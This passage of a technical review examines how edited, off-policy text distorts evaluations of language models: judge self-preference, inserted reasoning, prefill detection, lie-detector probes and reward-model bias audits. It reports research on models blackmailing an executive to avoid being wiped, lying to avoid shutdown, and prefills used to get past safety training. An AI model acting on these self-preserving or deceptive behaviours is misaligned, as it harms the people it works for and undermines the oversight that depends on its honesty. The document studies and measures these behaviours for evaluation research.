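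The choice of comparison model makes the result less certain. The writers from all four families rejected 13.7% to 17.5% of the edits, but their comparison models rejected 8.8% to 43.6%. A comparison model that rejects many edits could hide a real tendency of the writer to reject them. Guey and Bougault say that effects smaller than about 13 points remain possible. They used mid-tier models because the best ones made too few mistakes on these tasks.

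In 38 of 39 rejections, the writer's stated reason was a supposed flaw in the edit, and in only one was it a preference for the original. Some of these rejections may have been right. For example, one edit added a required name but spoiled the rhyme scheme of a limerick, which the program did not check.

Taste has little influence on a judgment when an edit clearly fixes something that a program can check. Most preference data involves more subjective questions about which answer is clearer or more helpful, and the finding may not apply there.

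### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Some experiments test the effect of authorship by changing only the label on a text. In a pilot, Guey and Bougault told judges either that they had written a draft or that another AI model had. The judges accepted 44.3% of good edits to drafts labelled as their own and 43.5% of those to drafts labelled as another model's. The pilot used only 11 drafts, and many rejections happened because the researchers had shown several nearly identical edits at once.

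According to Żatuchin, Chae and colleagues found that labelling a text as the judge's own changed the score the judge gave it. In the same study, self-preference disappeared on three of four measures once the researchers controlled for quality and for how harsh each judge was.

A label experiment shows how a judge reacts to being told who wrote a text, but not whether it would react to the text alone, which is what matters when the judge compares two unlabelled answers. If the prompt identifies one answer as the revision, though, that wording could also affect the score.

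### Why a judge might favour its own text

One proposed cause is that a model recognises its own writing and therefore scores it higher. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models better at identifying their own summaries also favoured them more. Xu and colleagues see the smaller bias after their instruction to ignore authorship as support for this explanation. But the instruction was about whether a person or an AI had written the text, so it could equally have reduced a general preference for AI writing. Żatuchin cites two teams that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

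The other main proposal is that judges favour text they find predictable. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the tokens in a text:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Wataoka and colleagues, whose work Żatuchin also reviews, found that judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so judges may favour their own text because it is familiar.

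Editing a fifth of a text can make the whole text noticeably more familiar to the judge. Suppose a 100-token answer has a perplexity of 5 for the judge. The same model then edits the answer, replacing 20 tokens that each had a probability of 10% with tokens that each have a probability of 50%. If the other 80 probabilities stay the same, the perplexity falls to about 3.6.

Style seems to account for part of the effect. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured self-preference against gold judgments. According to Żatuchin, it fell by a third to a half when they rewrote both answers in the same style. But neither recognition nor predictability easily explains why Claude Sonnet 4.5 and eight other judges chose their own answers less often than the baseline.

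Predictability would also help explain family preference, because related models are likely to find the same text predictable. Żatuchin cites two experiments that measured family preference without letting judges' scores for their own answers affect the result. Awuni and colleagues found that judges from four model families scored related models 3.4 to 8.4 points higher. Philipp and colleagues, who used doctors' ratings of medical answers as the standard, found an advantage of 6.6 points within the GPT family and 11.5 points within the Gemma family. In the data from Laurito and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not favour each other's text, but one pair of related models is weak evidence either way.

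### Which edited datasets are most exposed?

The risk is greatest when a model edits only one response in each pair, the same model or a close relative judges the pair, and the question is a matter of taste, such as which answer reads better. Only one response in each CLAIR pair is edited, so if GPT-4 Turbo were the judge, it would compare answers containing some of its own wording with originals written entirely by Llama. A high win rate for the edits would then reflect both real improvement and the judge's familiarity with the wording.

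If a model wrongly "corrects" a date in an answer and later judges the edited version, it may rate the answer as improved because the model still gives the wrong date a high probability. Checking the date against a reliable source would address this problem, whereas rewriting both answers in the same style would not.

Datasets are safer from this bias when the judge's preferences can't affect the score. In the experiment with critiques from reward models, Gemini rewrote the programming answers, but automatic tests decided whether the code worked. Editing both responses with the same model also helps, because any bonus for that model's style should be about the same for both. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote and restyled both the right and the wrong chat answers. Favouring its own style would therefore do little to raise a GPT-4o judge's score, though the judge might still have an advantage in finding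 the errors GPT-4o had inserted.

Model judges can also undervalue human edits. The HelpSteer3 edits, for example, may be less familiar to a model judge than the text they replaced. In the résumé experiments, most judges chose their own summaries over human ones. Judges also share a preference for model-written text, which suggests that a judge from another family would not be neutral either. Using such a judge could remove any bonus a model gives its own text, which a crossed design can measure, but the judge might still undervalue what a person wrote.

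This bias matters more when the two responses are close in quality. A bias of three or four points would rarely reverse the verdict on an edit that removes dangerous advice, but it could easily change which of two nearly equal edits is preferred, or which of two policies ranks higher when their win rates are only a few points apart.

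## What can edited transcripts show about a deployed model?

An edited transcript can show what a model does after certain text, but not how often the model would write that text itself. In the experiments below, researchers put words into a model's reasoning or earlier replies and let it continue. The continuation is on-policy given the edited transcript, but the transcript is off-policy, and the model might never have produced it.

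This makes it easy to confuse two claims. One is that the model does something when its transcript contains a certain text, and the other is that it does this in use. If T is the text and B is the behavior, then

$$P(B) = P(T)\,P(B\mid T) + P(\text{not }T)\,P(B\mid \text{not }T)$$

Researchers can edit text T into a transcript and measure P(B|T), the probability that the model then shows behavior B. How often the deployed model shows B also depends on P(T), the probability that it writes T itself, and on how often it shows B when it doesn't write T.

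Suppose evaluators insert a sentence that plans to hide a mistake, and the model goes on to hide the mistake in 60% of runs. If the model writes such a sentence itself in one conversation in 20, these sentences lead to hidden mistakes in 3% of conversations. If it writes one in 10,000, they do so in 0.006%. The edited test gives 60% in both cases because it doesn't measure how often the model writes the sentence itself. A frequency was also missing for the edited answers whose harm rate fell from 10% to 2%.

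Even P(B|T) can be misleading, because people seldom insert the exact sentence the model would have written, at a point where it would have written it. If they did, the inserted sentence would have the same effect as one the model sampled in an otherwise identical transcript, since a model responds only to the text so far.

### Inserting a sentence into a model's reasoning

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, compared inserted sentences with ones the model could have written itself. In their main scenario, the model plays Alex, a company's email assistant. Alex learns from the emails that Kyle, the new technology chief, will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before acting, sometimes respond by blackmailing him. The researchers collected chains of thought that ended in blackmail, and others from a whistleblowing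 scenario. They then inserted sentences that might discourage the act by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting a pause, for example.

The researchers wrote some of the off-policy sentences by hand and took others from different models' reasoning, or from the same model's reasoning in another context. For the on-policy version, they had the model generate a batch of possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. All three kinds of off-policy sentence had almost no effect on how often the model went on to blackmail or whistleblow. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behavior.

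The contrast was weaker in the lines just around the insertion. The table shows how the model's reasoning changed there and includes a similar test on mathematics problems.

| Scenario | Inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Plan shift |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | Handwritten | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
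| Whistleblowing | Resampled | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | Handwritten | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics | Resampled | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences were about twice as likely as resampled ones to have no effect, but the shares that shifted the model's plan differed by less than three percentage points. So a handwritten sentence often changed what the model wrote next without changing what it finally did. The classification covered only 128 characters on each side of the insertion, too few to show whether the model returned to its old plan. A plan shift was not always an improvement. In one example, the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led the model to consider reporting Kyle's affair so that the company would remove him before the wipe.

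On mathematics problems, it was the handwritten sentences that usually had an effect, so the blackmail result does not show that models generally ignore inserted text. Macar and colleagues suggest that this is because corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

The resampled sentences may also have differed from the handwritten ones in content. The researchers matched meanings with an automatic similarity score, which can be high for "I'm not sure" and "However, that's speculative" even though only the second rejects a particular idea. More specific objections in the resampled sentences could explain part of their larger effect. Making the inserted text more probable did not close the gap, since sentences written by an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities still had less effect than resampled ones.

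Deleting a sentence can be misleading too, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the reasoning. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, and the final decision hardly changed without them. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence, but someone who deleted such a sentence only once might have wrongly concluded that it had none.

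Longer stretches of transplanted reasoning can have a clear effect on a model's answers. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They took reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and pasted increasingly long portions of it after the same question with the hint removed. As the pasted portion grew, the model chose the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The pasted text was off-policy for the new prompt, but editing was a suitable method because the experiment tested how the text influenced the answer.

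The researchers selected reasoning that ended in blackmail, and the scenario was artificial, so these results don't measure how often the models would blackmail anyone in actual use. A sentence that prevents blackmail in every selected case could still make almost no difference in deployment if the situation never arises.

### Recovering from a disruption

Reasoning models usually recover from disruptions to their reasoning on problems they can already solve, as von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026). They took correct reasoning from nine open models and altered it at five points. Some changes were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model. Others added random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a false mathematical fact or a wrong step. The original model continued eight times from each altered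 version. In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem.

This need not conflict with the strong effects of handwritten sentences on mathematical reasoning, because the two experiments measured different things. The table above records changes in the next lines, whereas von Recum and colleagues counted correct final answers. A model can react to an insertion and still reach the outcome it would have reached without it, which makes an inserted doubt look unimportant in the blackmail scenario and makes the model look robust in mathematics.

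The models often reacted to an insertion by writing something like "Wait" and checking the previous step. Expressions of doubt, which normally appeared in 15.3% of sentences, became more common after the insertions and returned to normal within about five sentences. However, recovering from an inserted Wikipedia paragraph made the reasoning between 53% and 665% longer on average, depending on the model.

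Paraphrasing had the opposite effect on doubt. When another model reworded the reasoning so far without changing its meaning, the share of doubtful sentences afterwards fell to 7.6%. On mathematics, paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, and it also shortened the reasoning of seven of the nine models by 22% to 62%. The size of the edit may explain part of the difference, since paraphrasing changed all the earlier reasoning and the other interventions changed only the latest step. Still, an evaluator who tidies a transcript before replaying it could make a model seem less careful than it is.

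Which model wrote the earlier reasoning mattered much less than which model continued it. After a disruption, QwQ-32B usually solved 99.3% of the problems when it continued its own reasoning and 97.1% when it continued that of a far smaller model. The smaller model solved 65.3% when it continued its own reasoning and 67.1% when it continued QwQ's. Off-policy text therefore doesn't always change the outcome much, at least when a problem has one correct answer.

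The researchers tested only problems that all the models had solved and began with correct reasoning. High recovery rates there provide little evidence about whether the models recover from their own mistakes. The small models that learned to correct themselves in multiplication and Sudoku caught most injected errors but often missed their own.

### Replacing earlier replies in a conversation

In a conversation, a model's earlier replies become part of the prompt for its later ones. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects performance, using six kinds of task in which a user reveals the instructions gradually. All five models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, did worse than when they received the full instructions at once.

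To test whether the models' earlier replies affected their final answers, the researchers replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shorter transcripts don't explain the improvement. In a subset of 264 conversations, the score rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and by 0.068 when "Acknowledged" was repeated to match the original length.

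The average change was small, but scores rose substantially for some tasks and models and fell substantially for others. Replacing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software functions and lowered them by 0.133 on programming tasks. It raised the scores of four models but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's by 0.149. On pass-or-fail tasks, it turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. A test that uses neutral or borrowed replies could therefore make one model look better than it is in use and another look worse.

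Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-prompt version. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements may be due to chance, because they tried about six replacements per conversation and the models' outputs varied between runs. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

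The experiment also kept the user's later messages fixed. A real user who received a different reply might have asked a different question or noticed a misunderstanding earlier. Li and colleagues say their results leave out this effect. Any other test with a fixed history also leaves it out, so it can miss problems that build up between a model and its user.

A fixed history can still be used to estimate how often a model misbehaves if the history comes from real use. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method takes recent conversations, removes an older model's reply and has a new model write that reply instead. The share of bad replies serves as a forecast, which the company can check against real traffic after release. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the forecasts did much better than the baselines for types of misbehavior whose frequency changed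 by a factor of at least 1.5.

The forecast can predict rates because the new model writes the reply that graders count, and the prompts resemble the ones it will receive. The older model still wrote the earlier replies, which probably matters little in short exchanges and more in long tasks, where each step depends on what the model did before. OpenAI also tried this approach with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and warns that older public conversations may miss failures that occur in current traffic.

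### Do models notice that someone changed their text?

Models sometimes notice edits, and their behavior can change even when they don't mention them. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models process answers written by themselves and by each other. They measured the entropy of each model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model is confident about what comes next. Every model was more confident when processing its own text than when processing any other model's. The difference was nearly absent in the smallest models tested and grew with size. A version of Llama without chat training did not show this difference.

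Inserting an unexpected opening also made a model less certain. A chat model asked to "think of a food" usually has a favorite answer. When G. and Lindsey started the answer with "Haggis is", the rest of it had higher entropy than when the prompt had asked about haggis. This happened in all eight subjects they tried. They conclude that a model's behavior after such an insertion, known as a *prefill*, differs from its natural behavior. However, they ran several of the experiments on a single model, Llama 3.1 70B, and higher entropy is not enough to tell whether the model would act differently in a way that matters.

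Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested the effect on choices. They asked harmless questions, such as whether a model preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept the ones it answered the same way under seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option. They measured *detection* (the model says, when asked, that someone else wrote the text) separately from *resistance* (the model returns to its original preference).

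Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own unaltered text. With more explicit questioning, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. When the researchers inserted a complete earlier reply, the model resisted it without flagging it in 28% of cases, going back to its own preference. When they inserted the start of an answer, the model flagged the text but still continued in the inserted direction, also in 28% of cases. Writing style mostly affected whether the model detected an insertion, whereas a clash with its preference mostly affected whether it resisted.

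In some tests, evaluators insert a history of harmful actions and observe whether the model continues. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 said that 88% of such histories were not its own. If the model stops because the actions look foreign, the test makes it seem safer than it would be after taking similar actions itself. The 88% is hard to interpret, though, because the model may disown any harmful text, including its own, and the researchers had no comparable histories of harmful actions it had really taken.

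Other results show why such a comparison is necessary. On programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Some models were more likely to say that work was theirs if it had succeeded. In one case, the evaluation software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign that the text wasn't its own.

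Models seldom mention on their own that a reply has been edited. Wang and colleagues replaced single replies in ordinary conversations and tested 14 models. Several could identify the replacements when asked, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned one unprompted while continuing the conversation. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model took the text as its own just because it didn't mention the edit. The tested models are older than the best current ones, which may notice more.

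### Detectors trained on text the model did not write

Some safety methods look for signs of deception inside a model. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Developers need examples of lies and truthful answers to train a probe to detect deception, and writing these examples is much easier than catching a model lying.

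Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested whether this shortcut works. Their usual data were truthful and deceptive answers that people or leading models had written in advance. For comparison, they prompted the model under study to answer each question once truthfully and once deceptively. They trained probes on the prewritten answers and on the model's own answers, then applied each probe to both sets.

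A probe trained and tested on prewritten answers had the best results of all, but the same kind of probe did much worse when tested on the model's own answers. When the researchers set it to catch nearly all the lies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Testing only on prewritten answers would have missed this problem. Training the probe on the model's own answers avoided most of it.

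Such a failure could make a detector useless. Suppose 1% of a deployed model's answers are deceptive, and a probe catches 99% of them but also flags half of the truthful answers. In 1,000 answers, it flags about 10 deceptive ones and 495 truthful ones, so only about 2% of the answers it flags are deceptive.

The drop could have causes other than authorship. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that the prewritten answers were shorter and followed instructions better, which gave the probe a cleaner signal. Changing the subject matter also caused false alarms. In a summary of the work, they report that a probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, set to catch 90% of lies, flagged 0.3% of truthful answers when its training data matched the test data, but 3.7% or 14% when its training data came from other collections. The model's "own" lies were induced by instruction, so a probe that works on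 them might still miss lies the model tells unprompted.

Training on a model's own lies is also not enough to make a detector general. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) set up 12 situations that tempt models to lie, such as playing chess when playing too well would lead to shutdown. In many of these, they first asked the model a question neutrally to establish what it believed, then asked again under pressure. They trained Gemma 3 models on half of the types of lie to answer whether they had lied, then tested them on the other half.

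Hopkins and colleagues scored the detectors with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random lie above a random truthful answer, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Training raised the score from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie in the training data, but the score on new types was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than simply asking. They think the detectors learned features of each situation, such as agreeing with the user, instead of deception itself. Mislabelled examples may also have contributed, because a later check changed about a quarter of the labels.

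The two projects' findings are compatible. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a detector needs examples in the model's own words, and Hopkins and colleagues found that it also needs examples of the right kind of lie. For other tools that read activations, the benefit of on-policy text may be small. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes training a model to interpret another model's activations. Training on the studied model's own reasoning instead of web pages raised the benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.274.

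### When off-policy mistakes teach honesty better

Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that off-policy mistakes made better training data than on-policy ones, the opposite of what they expected. They trained GPT-4.1 on short dialogues in which the model gives a right or wrong answer, a user asks whether it lied, and the model replies truthfully. The on-policy mistakes were wrong answers GPT-4.1 had given when sampled ten times, and the off-policy mistakes were wrong answers it never gave. Both versions used the same questions and format, so the comparison isolates the source of the errors unusually well.

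Both versions learned to confess in the training format, but the off-policy version generalised much better. In one test, the researchers inserted a right or wrong answer and told the model to argue for it and conceal any mistake. The off-policy version confessed to wrong answers 48 points more often than to right ones, compared with 5 points for the on-policy version. It also did much better when the model had acted as a tutor with a secret goal, such as getting the user's email address. The tutoring test is stronger evidence about the model's own conduct because the model wrote its side of the conversation, although the researchers supplied the secret goal.

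The off-policy training taught the model to give wrong answers as well as to confess them. On factual questions that GPT-4.1 had originally answered correctly, the off-policy version gave wrong answers 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the on-policy version and 9% for the original model when the researchers ran it again.

How honest such a model is in use depends on both how often it makes mistakes and how often it confesses them. Suppose the off-policy version confesses 90% of its mistakes when asked and the on-policy version confesses 60%. At the measured error rates, the off-policy version would leave 4.8% of answers wrong and unconfessed, and the on-policy version would leave 4.4%. A test that inserts a mistake and asks for a confession would strongly favour the off-policy version, even though users would be slightly worse off with it.

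Chaurasia and colleagues could not explain why off-policy mistakes worked better. On-policy training gave nearly the same results whether the model had given the wrong answers often or only occasionally, which counts against the idea that a model learns little from confessing a mistake it believes. The experiments used one model and mostly one training run, so the result needs repeating. They recommend their off-policy version only for auditing a model, where extra factual errors matter less.

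### Which conclusions carry over to deployment?

Edited transcripts can show that a model is capable of a behavior. If a model continues a harmful plan after an inserted sentence, developers may want to fix this however rare the sentence is. But the result doesn't show how often the model does this in use, or whether it would start such a plan on its own.

Sampling the model sometimes gives an upper limit on the rate. If a certain kind of sentence never appears in 3,000 representative conversations, its true rate is probably below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Harm that depends on the sentence would then affect fewer than one conversation in 1,000, even if the sentence always led to harm. This limit does not cover cases where the same behavior occurs without the sentence.

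Comparing models on edited transcripts can mislead because it leaves out how often each model writes the inserted text itself. Suppose model A continues an inserted harmful plan 40% of the time and model B 20%, but A writes such a plan in one conversation in 1,000 and B in one in 100. This route then leads to harm in 0.04% of A's conversations and 0.2% of B's, a rate five times as high for B even though it looks safer in the edited test.

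If inserted text has no effect on a model, that is weak evidence that the same idea wouldn't influence the model if it arose naturally. The inserted sentence may not have fitted its surroundings, or the model may have treated it as text it hadn't written. For the same reason, a model that abandons a harmful plan written by an evaluator may not abandon one of its own. A detector's false-alarm rate on prewritten text also doesn't carry over to the model's own outputs, as the Llama probe showed.

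Edited transcripts are most informative when other people or systems can also alter the transcript in deployment. Some developers let users write the start of a model's reply, and attackers exploit this to get past safety training. A software tool can also return irrelevant or false text during a task. Inserting such text directly tests a situation the deployed model will face, although the overall risk also depends on how often that situation occurs.

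## How can the gap be measured and reduced?

The most reliable way to measure the off-policy gap is to have people rate edited and unedited responses to the same prompts, then compare the ratings. Other methods can help explain or reduce the gap, but they can't replace ratings of unedited responses.

### A direct audit

A team that wants to know how accurate a reward model is on a policy's outputs could run this audit:

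1. Take prompts at random from those the policy will receive in use, and sample two responses to each. These are the natural pairs.
2. Pick one response from each pair at random and have the editor change it, following the instructions used for the dataset under test. Swapping the edit in for the original gives the edited pairs.
3. Have the editor also answer each prompt from scratch, without seeing the policy's responses, and swap that answer in at the same place.
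4. Shuffle all the pairs and have people pick the better response in each, without telling them who wrote what. No rater should see two versions of the same pair.
5. Run the reward model on every pair and report how often it agrees with the raters, separately for each group.

To measure a failure rate, raters label responses individually, and the team reports the share of failures among the originals, the edits and the editor's own answers. All three groups use the same prompts, so only the responses differ. Razeghi derives the off-policy gap under the same condition.

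Testing the reward model on answers the editor wrote from scratch can help explain a gap. Suppose the model is right on 65% of natural pairs and 90% of edited ones. If it also reaches 90% on pairs with the editor's own answers, the gap probably comes from the editor's style or ability. If it reaches only 70%, the gap more likely comes from changing an existing text, which can, for example, leave a sentence that no longer fits its surroundings.

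With 400 natural pairs and an accuracy of 65%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times0.35}{400}}\approx 0.047$$

or about 4.7 percentage points either way. Halving it takes four times as many pairs. If the reward model is right on 90% of 400 edited pairs, the gap is 25 points, give or take about 5.5 if the two groups are independent. A gap that large is easy to detect. To get the margin on a gap down to three points, with accuracy near 65%, the team would need about 1,900 pairs in each group.

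Raters also disagree, which makes the results less certain. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had researchers compare 400 pairs of model answers without knowing which models had written them. The two annotators whose labels they kept agreed on only 266 pairs. An audit that used only pairs with agreement would have a margin of error of 5.7 points instead of 4.7. It would also leave out many close calls, on which the reward model is probably less accurate.

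Random labelling errors make the gap look smaller when they are equally common in both groups. If a random 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, a reward model with true accuracies of 65% and 90% will appear to have accuracies of 62% and 82%, so the measured gap will be 20 points instead of 25. Errors in only one group can create a gap where none exists, so the same raters should label every group, even if the editor already knows which edited response contains a mistake.

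### Rewriting a response twice

An audit can't show which part of an edit changed the reward score, because an editor may fix the spelling, add headings and make the tone more confident all at once. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to estimate the effect of one attribute, such as length or sentiment.

Comparing the average scores of long and short responses doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the long ones may differ in other ways too. It is better to have a language model shorten each response and compare the result with the original, but the model also changes other things. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute the researchers had asked it to change.

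RATE therefore has the model rewrite the text again to restore the attribute, and then compares the two rewrites. Both have corrected spelling, so the correction cancels out. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of response *y* that has the attribute, and Re(y, 0) one that lacks it. For a response that has the attribute to begin with, the estimated effect on the score is

$$\delta = r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

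and for one that lacks it,

$$\delta = r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

RATE averages δ over all the responses. It can also average the two groups separately, which is useful because removing an attribute may change scores by a different amount than adding it.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a reward model gives higher scores to answers with a confident tone, and starts with a confident answer that contains typing errors. The scores in this example are invented.

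| Version | Tone | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Original | Confident | Yes | 2.0 |
| First rewrite | Hesitant | No | 2.5 |
| Second rewrite | Confident | No | 3.0 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that confidence lowers the score by 0.5, but comparing the two rewrites shows that confidence raises it by 0.5. The original and the second rewrite are equally confident, so the one-point difference between them is a side effect of rewriting.

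That last comparison is a useful check on any edited dataset. If rewriting changed only the chosen attribute, a text rewritten twice would score the same as the original. When Reber and colleagues twice rewrote the sentiment of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the distribution of scores shifted.

The researchers tested RATE by estimating how much starting a film review with a vowel changes a reward model's score. The effect should be zero, but they added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6, and both of its rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the review with a single rewrite would therefore put the effect of the vowel at −2.0, while RATE compares the two rewrites and puts it at zero. As the researchers added more errors, the single-rewrite estimate and the simple comparison of averages both fell further below zero,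 but RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

On real reward models, comparing averages gave much larger effects for length than RATE did, so some of the apparent preference for long answers may come from other differences between long and short ones. The developers of one reward model had tried to remove several biases, including length bias, from an earlier model. RATE's estimates showed a smaller reduction in length bias than the averages did, and the new model may have begun to penalise complexity.

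Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the attribute, and they must change the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. The first assumption can easily fail for length. Shortening an answer may delete a fact, and lengthening it again may add only padding, so the comparison would measure the value of padding instead of detail. The attribute must also suit the text. When the researchers changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewrite mentioned clothes that were "annoyingly the same size".

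RATE can show why edits score higher. If adding headings raises the score by 0.5 points and an editor adds them to 60% of responses, the headings account for about 0.3 points of the average gain. RATE doesn't measure accuracy on the policy's outputs, because both texts it compares are rewrites.

### Later rewriting methods

RATE measures how a reward model responds to a feature, but people may respond the same way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrites to make answers longer, more list-like, vaguer, more flattering or heavier in jargon, and had people compare 100 pairs for each feature. The choices of preference models (reward models and judges) differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons. For reward models, the choices differed in more than half of the comparisons on vagueness and jargon, but in only about 15% of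 those on lists, where people also tended to prefer the rewritten version.

The researchers then trained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was rejected. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change on RewardBench. Both results came from tests on rewritten text, so they don't show how much the training helped on any policy's own samples.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, used double rewriting to test a training method that favours responses from which a decoder can reconstruct a representation of the prompt. To check for length bias, they had a model lengthen good answers and then shorten the longer versions. An ordinary reward model chose the shorter text only 24.6% of the time, and theirs chose it 48.0% of the time. When the lengthened answers were compared with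 long answers that drifted off topic, the ordinary model did no better than guessing, and theirs was right 64.2% of the time. These tests used only about 100 answers, so each figure has a margin of error of up to 10 points. The new model was also slightly less accurate on RewardBench's safety section, where the right response is often to refuse.

Both projects began with features the researchers had chosen. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to compare two responses and propose reasons why a reward model scored one higher, such as "restates the question first". They tested each reason by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. For one reward model, 48.4% of the trained model's reasons passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's.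 The reasons that failed may have been wrong, or the rewrites used to test them may have been faulty.

Testing in both directions partly protects against side effects. If rewriting always raises the score by fixing typing errors, removing a worthless feature will raise it too, and the feature will fail the test. But each change in score still includes the side effects. In one of the paper's examples, the rewriter was supposed to add a mention of the source to the answer "FM system", but it also corrected the answer to "FM systems". The score rose by 1.2 points, and there is no way to tell how much of that came from the correction.

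He and colleagues also inserted superficial features into rejected responses and trained three reward models on the results. The models' scores on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose by 1.0 to 8.5 points, 0.4 to 3.1 points more than with the same amount of ordinary preference data. But the researchers edited only the rejected responses, so the reward models could have learned to penalise signs of editing.

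Using several editors reduces the risk that one editor's habits explain a result. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had models from three companies write two versions of each response, one with a given feature and one without. They tested 17 suspected biases in a Skywork reward model that led RewardBench 2 at the time, and confirmed 10. One confirmed bias was that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. In a separate test, adding invented details about made-up events raised the score by an average of 2.5 points, although a judge preferred the version with more invented detail only 15.6% of the time.

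### How likely is the edited text under the policy?

A team with access to the policy's token probabilities can check how unusual an edit is without collecting new ratings. The team runs the policy over the edited text, records the probability of each token, and does the same for new samples from the policy. If the probabilities for most edits fall within the range seen in the samples, the edits at least resemble the policy's outputs.

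But an average over the whole response can hide the edit. Suppose an editor changes four words in a 200-token answer, and the policy's probability for each falls from 0.5 to 0.0001. If the other probabilities stay the same, a perplexity of 2 rises to only about 2.4, which may look normal. Yet the policy is about 600 trillion times less likely to write the edited answer than the original. So it is better to report the probabilities of the changed words separately, along with those of the words that follow.

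*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar approach for training data, which weights each token by how likely the text after it is under the current policy relative to the model that wrote the data. It is also best to compare edits with policy samples of similar length, because entropy averaged over tokens can be too low for longer responses (*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, 2026).

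Even a good measure of how probable the edited outputs are under the model can't establish whether their ratings apply to the outputs it actually produces. A change of spelling, for example, can make outputs improbable without changing their average rating. Edits can also hide the model's failures even when the edited outputs are probable.

### Crossing editors with judges

When language models both edit and judge responses, a crossed design can show whether a judge favours its own edits. Several models edit the same responses, and each model then judges every edit against the original, with the pair shown in both orders.

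The measured bias depends on which numbers the team compares. Awuni and colleagues showed this with four model families, using 9,312 judgments of answers instead of edits. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support on average, 7.6 points more than the 54.4% they got from the other judges. Comparing the 62.0% with the 46.0% that the Qwen judge gave other families' answers would suggest a 16-point bias, but part of that difference arose because Qwen's answers were the strongest. The Yi judge also gave its own family 7.6 points more than the other judges did, yet it seemed unbiased when its support for Yi's answers was compared with its support for other families', because Yi's answers were the weakest.

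For edits, the equivalent is to take one editor's work and subtract the other judges' average support from the support its own model gives:

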